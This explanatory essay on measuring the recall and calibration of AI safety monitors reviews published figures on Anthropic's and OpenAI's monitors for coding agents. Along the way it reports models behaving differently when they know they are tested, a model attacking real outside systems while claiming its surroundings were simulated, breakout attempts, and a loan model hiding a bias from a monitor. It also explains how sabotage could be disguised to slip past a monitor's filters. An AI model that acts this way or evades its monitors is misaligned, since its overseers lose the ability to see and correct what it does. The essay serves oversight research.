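*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft team's detectors for eight kinds of chatbot behaviour that may contribute to psychological harm, such as claiming to be conscious. On outside collections of conversations, the team checked only replies that the detectors flagged, so it says it cannot estimate recall or how common the behaviours are.

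Labelling a few unflagged cases allows a correction, but a fragile one. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, imagine a cancer scan after which doctors biopsy most patients with abnormal results and few of the others:

| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 400 |
| Patients biopsied | 75 | 40 |
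| Cancers found | 50 | 5 |
| Estimated cancers in the whole group | 67 | 50 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But doctors biopsied only a tenth of the patients with normal scans, so each of the five missed cancers represents ten. Correcting both the detected and missed cancers for the share of patients biopsied gives a recall of 67 / 117, or 57%.

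The corrected recall would have been 77% if the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, 87% if they had found one, and 100% if they had found none. Cronin and Vickers also re-examined a study that reported a corrected recall of 100% for a cervical cancer test. One missed cancer would have lowered it to 70%.

The correction assumes that, within each group, the biopsied patients resemble those who weren't biopsied. A developer who reads unflagged transcripts only after users complain can't make that assumption. Medical researchers have often overlooked the bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies from major journals.

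Weather services have had the same problem. Hales (1987), in *An Examination of the National Weather Service Severe Local Storm Warning Program*, describes how the Oklahoma City office began to search for storm damage after the event in 1983. Staff contacted only the counties they had warned. The counts of events with and without a warning below are calculated from the published hit rates:

| | 1982 | 1983 |
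|---|---|---|
| Counties warned | 563 | 551 |
| Severe events recorded | 258 | 499 |
| Events with a warning | 131 | 364 |
| Events without a warning | 127 | 135 |
| Hit rate (recall) | 51% | 73% |

The office issued about as many warnings and recorded about as many misses as before, but it found nearly three times as many hits. Hales credits part of the office's improvement over the decade to better science and technology, and a significant part to the surveys.

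### Auditing the unflagged cases

The direct remedy is to label a random sample of the cases that the monitor left alone. Suppose a monitor catches 50 harmful cases and misses another 50, which are hidden among a million unflagged ones. Its recall is 50%. An audit of 10,000 unflagged cases will find half a harmful case on average, so each one it does find stands for 100:

| Harmful cases found | Chance | Estimated misses | Estimated recall |
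|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0 | 100% |
| One | 31% | 100 | 33% |
| Two or more | 9% | 200 or more | 20% or less |

No possible result of this audit gives the right answer. If it finds no misses, there could still be as many as 300 by the rule of three, which would put recall at 14%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 50 misses, the developer would have to label about 58,000 cases.

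A developer can improve the estimate by sampling risky-looking cases more often. Suppose the 10,000 unflagged cases with the highest scores contain 45 of the 50 misses, and the other 990,000 contain five. The developer labels 5,000 cases from each group. A case in the top group has a one in two chance of selection, so each harmful case found there counts as two. In the other group the chance is one in 198, so each counts as 198. This weighting corrects for the uneven sampling. On average, the audit finds 22.5 harmful cases in the top group and about 0.025 in the other, so the estimate averages 22.5 × 2 + 0.025 × 198, or about 50.

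The estimate is right on average however the developer divides the 10,000 labels, but its typical error (the standard deviation) depends on the split:

| Cases from the top group | Cases from the rest | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (the same chance for every case) | 9,900 | ±70 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | ±32 |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | ±70 |

The last split is as bad as no weighting. Each harmful case found in the larger group would count as 990, so finding even one by chance would badly distort the estimate.

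Even when weighting works, it leaves more uncertainty about misses among low-scoring cases. If the audit finds no misses in 5,000 such cases, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 600 misses in that group, compared with 300 after an unweighted audit. Attackers try to get low scores, so developers worried about them should keep a large share of the labels for cases that look harmless.

Pinterest uses weighted sampling to estimate what share of views goes to posts that break its rules (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). Each day the system samples posts in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score, with a small constant added to the score so that every viewed post has some chance of selection. A language model then labels the sample. These samples contained 6 to 11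 times as many violations as samples of the same size weighted by views alone.

In a simulation by the same team, using the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power, which concentrates the sample on the riskiest posts, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with the plain score, even though a fifth of the sampled posts were violations. When the team made the risk score much less accurate, the interval widened by 63% but the estimate stayed unbiased. The scores therefore don't have to be calibrated to guide an audit, so a developer can use a monitor's raw scores to choose cases for checking its calibration.

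Other methods select cases for labelling to suit a particular measure. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant, 2020) updates the sampling probabilities as labels arrive, for problems with as few as one positive case per million. *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (2021) recommends Poisson sampling, which decides separately for each case whether to label it, and finds that it outperforms the better-known importance sampling.

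A developer who samples unevenly and forgets to reweight can get misleading figures. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) audited a language model that rates chatbot replies for unsupported assertions. For one type of prompt, the rater's precision was 67% on 81 deliberately hard cases but 96% (23 of 24) on a representative sample.

### The verification tax

Calibration needs labels across the whole range of scores, so it is harder to measure than accuracy. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, derives how precisely anyone can estimate the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. If the classifier mislabels a share ε of cases and the evaluator has *m* random labelled cases, the best achievable error shrinks in proportion to

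$$\left(\frac{L\varepsilon}{m}\right)^{1/3}$$

Here *L* limits how quickly the gap between confidence and accuracy can change with confidence. With *B* bins, treating the gap as constant within each bin causes an error of up to *L*/*B*. Narrower bins reduce that error but contain fewer labels, so the noise grows as $\sqrt{\varepsilon B/m}$. Setting this noise equal to the error from binning gives the best number of bins and the cube root in the formula above. To halve the overall error, an evaluator needs eight times as many labels.

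Wang also studies an evaluator who can choose which confidence levels to label. The evaluator first finds out where the classifier is overconfident and where it is underconfident, then spends the remaining labels where the direction is clear. According to the paper, the error then shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\varepsilon/m}$, so halving it takes only four times as many labels. With 10,000 labels and *L* set to 1, the formulas give:

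| Share of cases mislabelled | Random labels | Chosen labels |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 2.5 points | 0.4 points |
| 5% | 1.7 points | 0.2 points |
| 1% | 1.0 points | 0.1 points |

These figures leave out constant factors, so they show how the limits scale rather than their exact size. They also qualify Wang's slogan that better models are harder to audit. As a classifier improves, the limit falls in absolute terms and rises only as a proportion of the error rate, from about a sixth in the top row to all of it in the bottom row.

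Labels are also nearly useless for detecting miscalibration as large as the error rate when the number of labels, *m*, times the error rate, ε, is below about 1, meaning that the evaluator expects less than one error in the sample. Even above this threshold, small miscalibration can be hard to detect. Suppose a classifier is 99% confident in every label but only 98% accurate. In 100 cases, the evaluator would expect two errors instead of one, and can't reliably tell these apart from a single sample. Larger miscalibration is easier to find, and if the classifier were only 80% accurate, 30 labels would almost certainly reveal the problem. Measuring the ECE is harder than detecting miscalibration. With randomly sampled cases, measuring it to within one point at a 1% error rate takes on the order of 10,000 labels.

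The cube-root limit assumes that many scores lie close to 1 − ε and that the calibration gap changes smoothly. Wang's upper and lower bounds still differ by a logarithmic factor. The argument for chosen labels has a more serious weakness, because it assumes that the gap can stay near zero only over a narrow range of scores. *L* limits only how fast the gap can change, so the gap could hover around zero over a wide range, where the evaluator would never learn its direction. In a test on MMLU, a set of exam questions, 2,000 chosen labels were enough to estimate the ECE of three models to within about 0.8 to 0.9 points. The gain is therefore real in some cases, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

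The main caution for monitors is that ε counts every misclassification equally, whether it is a false alarm or a missed harm. The example monitor mislabels about 1% of cases, so a sample of 100 contains one expected error. Any error in the sample is almost certainly a false alarm, because out of a million cases the monitor raises 9,999 false alarms and misses ten harms. An evaluator would need 100,000 random cases to expect one missed harm.

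Wang also proves that an evaluator can't determine calibration without true labels, no matter how many times a model checks its own answers or another model's. Two classifiers can give identical scores for identical inputs even if one is right far more often. A second AI model can still supply useful labels, but only if someone has checked a sample of them against the truth.

### Error bars and pass-or-fail tests

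The terms of the Brier decomposition need error bars too. In small samples, the usual formulas overstate both miscalibration and resolution, because they count chance differences between groups as real ones. Suppose a monitor gives ten cases a score of 0.4, and the score is exactly right. The observed frequency of harm will still differ from 0.4 by luck, by 0.15 in a typical sample. The standard correction estimates the average square of this chance difference and subtracts it from both terms. For a group of *n* cases with an observed frequency *f*, the amount to subtract, before weighting by group size, is

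$$\frac{f(1-f)}{n-1}$$

Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, derives error bars for both the corrected and the uncorrected terms. One example uses ten years of daily forecasts for Dresden, each giving the probability that the next day would be more than 5°C warmer than normal for the season. These are the corrected terms, with ranges of two standard deviations:

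| Term | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0.0004 ± 0.0009 |
| Resolution | 0.054 ± 0.007 |
| Uncertainty | 0.141 ± 0.008 |

More than 3,000 forecasts were enough to show that the forecasts had resolution, but not enough to show whether they were miscalibrated. The event being forecast was also fairly common, occurring on about 17% of days. For rarer harms, a sample of the same size would contain far fewer events.

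Siegert's method assumes independent cases, which is doubtful for weather on consecutive days and for transcripts from the same user or the same long task. Akpinar and colleagues found that flagged behaviours clustered within conversations, so error bars calculated as if every reply were independent will be too narrow. A developer should resample whole conversations rather than individual replies.

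Some developers may prefer a pass-or-fail verdict on calibration to an estimate of it. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) presents tests that give such a verdict, with a controlled chance of failing a good forecaster. The tests can be set to reject only overconfidence, so that a cautious forecaster passes. They can also tolerate trivial deviations, which would otherwise cause a failure given enough data. Valentin designed them for forecasts of continuous quantities such as temperature or a robot's position, not for yes-or-no outcomes such as harm.

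A simple version of the same ideas applies to risk scores. For a monitor, the dangerous error is understating risk. If it gives 1,000 cases a 1% chance of harm each, about ten should be harmful. A one-sided test at the 5% level fails the monitor if 16 or more are harmful, and never fails it for too few. If the developer can tolerate a true rate of up to 1.5%, the threshold for failure rises to 23.

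A pass is weak evidence when events are rare. If the true rate were 1.5%, the test without a tolerance would pass the monitor more than half the time. Testing several score levels makes a well-calibrated monitor more likely to fail at least one test, so Valentin's simplest method divides the 5% by the number of tests.

### When the labels are wrong

All of these methods treat the reviewers' labels as correct. Suppose reviewers label a million cases, of which 100 are harmful. They recognise all 100 but wrongly mark 0.1% of the harmless cases as harmful. That adds about 1,000 false labels, so only about one in eleven of the cases they label harmful are harmful.

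The effect on measured recall depends on whether the monitor and the reviewers make the same mistakes. The example monitor catches 90 of the 100 real harms, so its true recall is 90%. If it flags the 1,000 harmless cases mislabelled as harmful no more often than other harmless cases, it flags about ten of them, and its measured recall is 100 / 1,100, or 9%. If the mislabelled cases are borderline ones that the monitor also flags, its measured recall is 1,090 / 1,100, or 99%.

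Developers can correct the measured base rate if they know the reviewers' error rates. The Rogan-Gladen correction does this with the earlier formula for estimating a base rate from a monitor's flags, using the reviewers' recall and false-positive rate in place of the monitor's. It is just as sensitive to small errors in the false-positive rate. In the example, using the true false-positive rate of 0.1% gives the correct figure of 100 harms in a million, but an estimate of 0.09% would give 200. Measuring the rate that precisely takes about 100,000 cases known to be harmless. Dobi and colleagues therefore use most of their checking budget on harmless cases. They report the uncorrected figure unless the false-positive rate is at least about a tenth of the measured base rate.

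Reviewing the positive labels again is cheaper. If a second reviewer made independent mistakes at the same rate, checking the 1,100 positive labels would leave only one false positive. But real reviewers tend to make mistakes on the same cases. At Pinterest, the posts that the language model wrongly labelled as violations typically came close to breaking the rules. A majority vote of three human reviewers scored about 3 points higher on F1 than a single reviewer, so even trained reviewers add noise to the labels.

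Labelling errors that vary between groups can also create false differences between them. The rater in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* agreed with a balanced audit on 92% of cases, but its false-positive rate ranged from 3% to 33% depending on the type of prompt. If a developer used labels from such a rater to compare a monitor's performance on two kinds of traffic, the rater's errors might account for any difference.

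### Categories too vague to label

For some categories, careful reviewers disagree because the category is unclear. Developers want monitors to detect intentional misalignment, in which an agent knowingly acts against its instructions or its developer's rules. Suppose an agent deletes a failing test from a program. If it wrote beforehand that nobody would notice, reviewers will probably agree on the label. Without that note, the same deletion could be sabotage or a clumsy attempt to tidy up.

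Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. One of their cases is a model that summarises loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. Researchers can't tell from the summaries alone whether it was hiding its reasons or had picked up a habit without any aim to mislead.

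Role-play causes a similar problem. Researchers often elicit deception by placing a model in a fictional scenario, and the model may only be playing the part. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so it may say something false sincerely. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest varying the scenario to see whether the behaviour changes as it would if the model were deceiving deliberately. This requires an experiment for each kind of case, rather than the single reading of a transcript that an ordinary label needs.

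If developers drop the unclear cases from a test, the measured recall applies only to blatant misconduct, and the test leaves out the kind of transcript that an agent produces when it hides its reasoning. If they keep those cases, a calibrated score is at best the probability that a reviewer would call the transcript misaligned.

Narrower categories are easier to label. Akpinar and colleagues chose to detect specific chatbot behaviours because harm to the user depends on circumstances that a monitor can't see. Even so, a human annotator agreed with the language model that labelled their data 83% to 99% of the time, depending on the behaviour. For an agent, a developer could replace "intentional misalignment" with "disabled logging without permission", which reviewers can check against records of the agent's actions. The score would then be the probability of that event, not of other rule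 violations.

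## Where does the comparison with weather forecasting fail?

A rain forecast does not change the chance of rain, but a forecast that the oil price will rise can change the price by prompting people to buy oil. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses these examples to distinguish "level-one" systems, which predictions don't affect, from "level-two" systems, which respond to them. Hospital patients are a level-two system because doctors act on predictions. The users and AI agents that a monitor watches are also a level-two system, so meteorologists' methods need some changes before they can be applied to monitors.

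### Users and models can adapt

Suppose a monitor gives a score of 0.9 to 200 requests, of which 180 are harmful, and 0.2 to another 1,000, of which 200 are harmful. Both scores are calibrated. Attackers then find out which wordings score high, and reword 100 of the 180 harmful requests so that they score 0.2. Now 80% of the 100 requests still at 0.9 are harmful, as are 27% of the 1,100 at 0.2. The monitor hasn't changed, but its higher score now overstates the risk and its lower score understates it. Disguised wording matters in practice too, since some guard models were far worse calibrated on jailbreak prompts than on plain requests.

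Models may also behave differently when they are observed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The author calls these results very tentative, and they concern tests rather than monitors. But if models misbehave less in tests than in ordinary use, a monitor calibrated on test transcripts will tend to understate the risk elsewhere.

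Anthropic's own audits point to a similar problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

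### Staying calibrated against an opponent

A monitor's probabilities can stay calibrated even when an opponent adapts to them, as long as the developer keeps learning the outcomes. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) studied a game in which a forecaster states a probability of rain each day and an opponent decides whether it rains. They proved that the forecaster can guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the opponent does.

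The forecaster has to randomise. If she followed a fixed rule, the opponent could work out each forecast in advance, make it rain whenever she was about to say less than 50%, and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast would then be at least 50 points from the observed frequency. If she instead picks at random between 45% and 55%, the opponent has to decide the weather without knowing which she will pick, so it rains about equally often after either forecast. If it rains half the time, both forecasts are five points off. If it rains more often, she moves to a higher pair.

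Hart gives a short proof. A forecaster who knew the opponent's strategy could state the true chance of rain each day, and would be calibrated. The minimax theorem implies that, in a game with finitely many strategies where players may randomise, a player who has a good reply to every strategy of the opponent also has a single strategy that does well against all of them. Rounding the forecasts to *N* evenly spaced values makes the game finite, so the theorem applies. After *N*³ days, the expected average gap between forecasts and frequencies is at most 1/*N*. Guaranteeing an expected gap of at most 10 percentage points therefore takes 1,000 days, and guaranteeing one of at most one point takes a million.

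Gupta and Ramdas (2022) explain in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that the opponent may see everything except the forecaster's random choices. A monitor that scores finished text meets this condition because the text exists before the monitor draws its score.

Developers can also use a simpler method without randomising. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, replace each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. If 40 of the first 100 cases that a monitor scored 0.7 were harmful, the next case with that score gets 0.4. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by as much as the original scores' miscalibration had added to it, even against an opponent. The new scores are not guaranteed to be calibrated, but a randomised version of the method also guarantees calibration.

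This is a strong argument for continual recalibration, and the benefit extends to decisions. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2025) shows that forecasts are calibrated exactly when acting on them leaves no regret in the long run. If a monitor's scores are calibrated, an overseer who applies the cost-loss rule to them could not have done noticeably better by always responding differently to a particular score, whatever the cost and loss are.

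The guarantee is weak when harm is rare, though. If one case in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that scores every case at zero has an average gap of only 0.01 percentage points. Hart's proof guarantees a gap that small only after a trillion cases. Recalibration is more useful within the review queue, where harm is more common and reviewers label every case.

The guarantee also covers the whole record, not the current week. Suppose 40% of the first 1,000 cases with a certain score were harmful, and attacks then push the share to 80% for the next 100. The share across all 1,100 cases rises only to 44%. A developer can give recent cases more weight, but each estimate then relies on fewer labels.

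Recalibration can't preserve a monitor's resolution. If attackers learn to make harmful requests score exactly like harmless ones, a recalibrated monitor will end up assigning every request the same probability of harm, the base rate.

Foster and Vohra's forecaster can stay calibrated using only past forecasts and outcomes, without looking at a weather map. Staying calibrated for a year therefore doesn't show that a monitor can recognise harm. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise, since a forecaster can't bring it down to zero without separating the rainy days from the dry ones.

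### Warnings can erase the outcome

Recalibration depends on learning how each case turned out, which a monitor prevents when it blocks a request. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hospital model that predicts a dangerous drop in blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and drugs that prevent the drop. Anyone who then compares the predictions with the outcomes will think the model overestimates risk, and it will look less accurate the more effective the treatment is. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* makes the related point that weaker discrimination after a model goes into use may be a sign of benefit.

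Acting on a monitor's score can change the outcome so much that no score is correct. Suppose a certain kind of request would cause damage 80% of the time, and the developer blocks every request that scores 0.1 or more. If the monitor gives these requests 0.8, the developer blocks them all and the observed frequency of damage is zero. If the developer then recalibrates the score to zero, the requests go through and 80% of them cause damage.

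When a monitor's prediction triggers a block, the predicted damage never happens, so the Brier score penalizes an honest high prediction. For each blocked request, an honest 0.8 adds a penalty of 0.64, while a prediction of 0.1, just high enough to trigger the block, adds only 0.01. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that every strictly proper score can reward inaccurate predictions when the predictions influence the outcome. In the paper's simulations, errors of more than 5–10% were common.

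*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proposes making a separate forecast for each possible action. For example, a monitor might forecast an 80% chance of damage if the developer allows a request and no chance if the developer blocks it, and both forecasts can be correct. But a developer who blocks every such request can't check the forecast for allowing them. Allowing a random share of these requests would provide the evidence, much as a randomised trial does in medicine. That may be acceptable for spam, but not for requests for help with a biological weapon.

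A more practical solution is to redefine the predicted event as a text violating the developer's policy. Reviewers can then label a blocked request as easily as an allowed one, and the label doesn't depend on what the monitor did. Most benchmarks for guard models already work this way. Offline monitors, which review an agent's actions afterward, also avoid the problem, unless someone steps in before the damage occurs.

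The new definition creates a problem for the cost-loss rule, which needs the probability of damage, because not every violation causes damage. If a request has an 80% chance of violating the policy and one violation in 50 leads to damage, the chance of damage is 1.6%. If only one in 5,000 does, the chance is 0.016%. With the earlier costs of 10 dollars for a review and 10,000 dollars for a harm, the overseer should review the request in the first case but not in the second. Nobody can learn from records of blocked requests which rate is right.

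Some harm also leaves little trace in the text. In one incident Anthropic investigated, a model broke into another organisation's system, and the company's offline monitor flagged nothing when given only the instructions, actions and results. Anthropic suggests this may be because the transcript alone doesn't make clear that any harm occurred.

With agents, a block also changes what happens next. When Anthropic restarted its models from points where a different monitor would have blocked them, one model often tried similar actions again, while another generally gave up the attack. Such replays, run in a closed environment, can give a developer some idea of what a block prevented, but Anthropic ran only a limited number.

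A developer also should not count every block as a confirmed violation when retraining the monitor. Balcarcel and colleagues describe how a similar problem could arise in a hospital. A model gives one group of patients a 9% chance of survival, and doctors reserve a life-support treatment for patients with at least a 10% chance. Without the treatment, more of the group die, and the retrained model lowers their predicted chance to zero. Retraining a monitor on its own blocks would reinforce its mistakes in the same way.

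### Most test attacks are invented

Finley had 51 real tornadoes to check his forecasts against after only three months. Developers have few real attacks by their own AI agents, so they write or generate synthetic ones. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic assess their offline monitors this way, and that the results are informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) found that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from 0.5% to 23%, depending on how they produced the test cases.

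Synthetic attacks distort estimated probabilities of harm as well as miss rates. Suppose 10% of synthetic attacks and 0.1% of harmless transcripts receive a certain score. That score multiplies the odds of harm by 100, so at a base rate of one in 1,000 it implies a 9% chance of harm. If only 2% of real attacks receive the score, the correct figure is 2%. The developer would overestimate the chance of harm by a factor of more than four, even with perfect measurements of everything else.

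Developers need synthetic attacks mainly to estimate recall, because they can measure precision and the false-positive rate from real traffic alone. A bad result on synthetic attacks is more trustworthy than a good one, since a monitor that misses crude invented attacks is unlikely to do well against subtle real ones.

Real cases are slowly becoming available. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the miss rate of a monitor that detects cheating, using real examples its staff had identified by hand. This avoids invented data, but examples that people notice are probably more obvious than average. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate AISI security test in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

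In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its new offline monitors would have caught two of three earlier incidents in which a model had targeted real outside systems during a security exercise. Anthropic had found the incidents by searching its transcripts. In the third incident, Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, although it was connected to the real internet. Because of this reasoning, the monitor judged that the model was causing no real harm.

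The model's reasoning helped the monitor catch one of the other incidents. Anthropic thinks the monitor would probably have missed that one too if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it. So hiding a model's reasoning from the monitor would not be a reliable fix.

A synthetic test could easily miss this weakness. In a simulated copy of the incident, the model's claim to be in a simulation is true, so a monitor that believes the claim makes no factual error. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking the people it targeted were simulated. They found similar results in other companies' models and warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder.

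Three incidents can reveal a weakness, but they are too few to measure recall. With two catches out of three, the 95% Wilson interval for recall runs from 21% to 94%. That range assumes the incidents are independent and typical, but all three took place in exercises built by the same outside company. They provide little evidence about how the monitors would handle an agent that quietly sabotages a research project.

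### Verification results expire

An AI developer can replace a monitored system overnight, whereas weather patterns shift over years. For example, peralice published a post saying that models often don't stop cheating when it is obvious that they are being tested. Four days later, peralice tested a new model, Fable 5.2, and the finding was already out of date.

Anthropic found that rates of misconduct can differ greatly between versions of a model. In simulated security exercises designed to provoke misconduct, Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 33%. If a monitor's score of 0.9 was calibrated for the older model, adjusting for the new base rate lowers it to 0.49 for the newer one. In another set of tests, attempts to break out of a closed environment fell from 59% of runs to none, so any alarm about a breakout attempt in the newer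 model's runs would have been false.

Those calculations assume that harmful transcripts from both models look alike to the monitor, but the transcripts may differ. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that allow monitors to catch misbehaviour in new models. They found that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A newer model could therefore misbehave less often but be harder to catch when it does.

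Collecting enough labels can take so long that the result no longer applies. If a developer screens 100,000 transcripts a week and one in 10,000 is harmful, it takes 30 weeks to collect 300 harmful cases, even if reviewers find every one. By then the developer may have changed the model, the policy and the monitor itself.

Developers can respond by verifying more often. They can keep a fixed collection of labelled transcripts and run each new version of the monitor on it within hours, which shows whether the monitor has become worse at familiar cases. They need new transcripts when there is a new version of the monitored model, and they have to recheck the old labels when the policy changes, because some of the old violations may now be allowed.

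Automatic recalibration is quicker still, but it can hide the reason for a change. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two hospitals that examine tumours differently. A model from the first hospital predicts cancer recurrence poorly at the second, so staff there adjust it to fit their own patients. If the second hospital is about to adopt the first one's method of examining tumours, the original model will soon predict better there than the adjusted one. Swaminathan and colleagues accept recalibration, but they want investigators to look for the cause first.

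The same applies if a monitor's score of 0.8 used to be right and only half of the cases that receive it now turn out to be harmful. Lowering the score to 0.5 would make the figures match, but the best response depends on what changed:

| Possible cause | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| The share of harmless traffic has grown, but the kinds of cases are the same | Convert all the scores to the new base rate |
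| Reviewers have started to apply a narrower policy | Relabel a sample of older cases under the new policy, then recalibrate |
| Attackers have reworded their requests to score lower | Audit low-scoring cases and retrain the monitor |
| The developer counts only actual damage, and blocks now prevent more of it | Keep the scores and verify them against policy violations instead |

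## What do developers report about deployed monitors?

Most public figures on monitors in everyday use come from Anthropic and OpenAI. GovAI, a research centre for AI policy, knows of no other company that has published anything about offline monitoring of its own agents. The figures appear in risk reports, blog posts, news coverage and system cards (the documents that accompany new models). Few of these figures are verification measures, but readers can use them to calculate some.

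### Anthropic's monitor for coding agents

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for sabotage by Claude Code, the coding agent the company's staff use. For more than 90% of employees, a Claude model checks at least 10% of the agent's code edits and system commands. Each check covers everything the agent has done in the task so far. If a tenth of actions are checked at random, sabotage in the last step of a task has a 10% chance of being included in a check, while sabotage followed by 30 more steps has a 96% chance.

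The monitor raises about 10,000 flags a week. A second model removes common kinds of false positive, and a tool summarises the rest. A researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. Neither the monitors nor the staff detected any action in real use that would contribute significantly to the sabotage scenarios in the report.

Anthropic tested the monitor's recall on four small collections of attacks:

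| Test cases | Number | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle attacks with simulated tool results | 187 | 91% |
| Simple attacks supplied by the UK's AI Security Institute | 37 | 100% |
| Attacks supplied by other outside researchers | 46 | 98% |
| Real transcripts edited by hand to contain an attack | 5 | 100% |

The edited transcripts are probably the most realistic, but a monitor that misses 45% of such attacks would catch all five about one time in twenty.

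These figures also cover only the first stage, because Anthropic did not test the filter that removes false positives. If the filter lets through 90% of the attacks that reach it, recall on the 187 subtle attacks would fall from 91% to 82%, and if it lets through 60%, recall would fall to 55%. An agent hiding sabotage would have reason to make it look like a common mistake, which such a filter is likely to discard.

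The 20 transcripts can't be used to estimate the monitor's precision, because they come from what is left after filtering the week's 10,000 flags. Even if they were a random sample of those flags and all of them were harmless, up to 14% of the flags could still be harmful at the usual 95% confidence level. Reading 20 random flags a week for a year, and finding them all harmless, would lower that limit to about 0.3%, which still allows for about 30 harmful flags a week.

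The report gives the number of flags but not the number of checks, so a reader can't calculate the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. If the monitor checked a million harmless cases a week, 10,000 false flags would be a rate of 1%. If it checked ten million, the rate would be 0.1%.

Employees are another safeguard because Claude Code asks them to approve many commands before running them. Anthropic found this review weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. It says users stop being careful because nearly all the commands are harmless. A low base rate can therefore reduce the recall of human reviewers as well as the precision of monitors.

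In April, Anthropic clarified a similar point about partial testing. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the model Claude Mythos Preview, it revised the text to explain that red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a safeguard, had covered only one key component of a monitoring system.

### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

OpenAI described its own monitor in March 2026. The company had monitored tens of millions of agent trajectories (complete records of a task) over five months, according to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026). About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them during deliberate red-teaming. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which covers rare and serious misconduct such as coherent scheming.

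A thousand alerts in at least ten million trajectories is at most one in 10,000, so even if every alert were wrong, the false-positive rate at this severity would be no more than about 0.01%. At roughly 50 a week, there are few enough alerts for staff to read them all. The precision is unknown without a count of the alerts reviewers confirmed.

The absence of top-level alerts is harder to interpret, because there would be none if the agents never schemed or if the monitor could not recognise scheming. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure the false-negative rate on open-ended real traffic, and that doing so will require more targeted tests.

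OpenAI offers two pieces of evidence on its monitor's recall. The monitor scored perfectly on a test in which agents try to sabotage code changes, although OpenAI considers that test easier in several respects than real use. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported independently. GovAI objects that this second result means little if employees only notice obvious misconduct. Suppose agents misbehave 100 times, obviously in 20 cases and subtly in 80, and employees report ten of the obvious ones. A monitor that catches every obvious case and a quarter of the subtle ones would flag all ten reported cases, but its recall would be only 40%.

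OpenAI's monitoring coverage is unusually high, with less than 0.1% of traffic unmonitored. But 0.1% of ten million trajectories is 10,000, ten times the number of moderate alerts. The unmonitored traffic comes mainly from custom or local setups, so misconduct could be more or less common there than in monitored traffic.

### GovAI's criticism

From what Anthropic and OpenAI have published, GovAI concludes, outsiders can't assess how effective their offline monitoring is overall. Its main complaint about Anthropic is the untested filter, since later stages can discard an attack that the first monitor caught. It recommends that companies:

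1. report what fraction of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment;
2. report what fraction of synthetic attacks the whole pipeline sends to human reviewers;
3. report what fraction of those attacks the reviewers escalate;
4. report how long it takes to detect an attack;
5. make synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks they stand for.

Multiplying the first three figures gives the share of attacks that a company responds to. If it monitors 90% of its traffic, the pipeline sends 80% of the attacks in that traffic to reviewers, and reviewers escalate 75% of those, the company responds to 54% of attacks. Publishing only the 80% would make its monitoring look more effective than it is. Reviewers don't always escalate correct flags; Anthropic's staff, for example, have wrongly dismissed some on its training environments.

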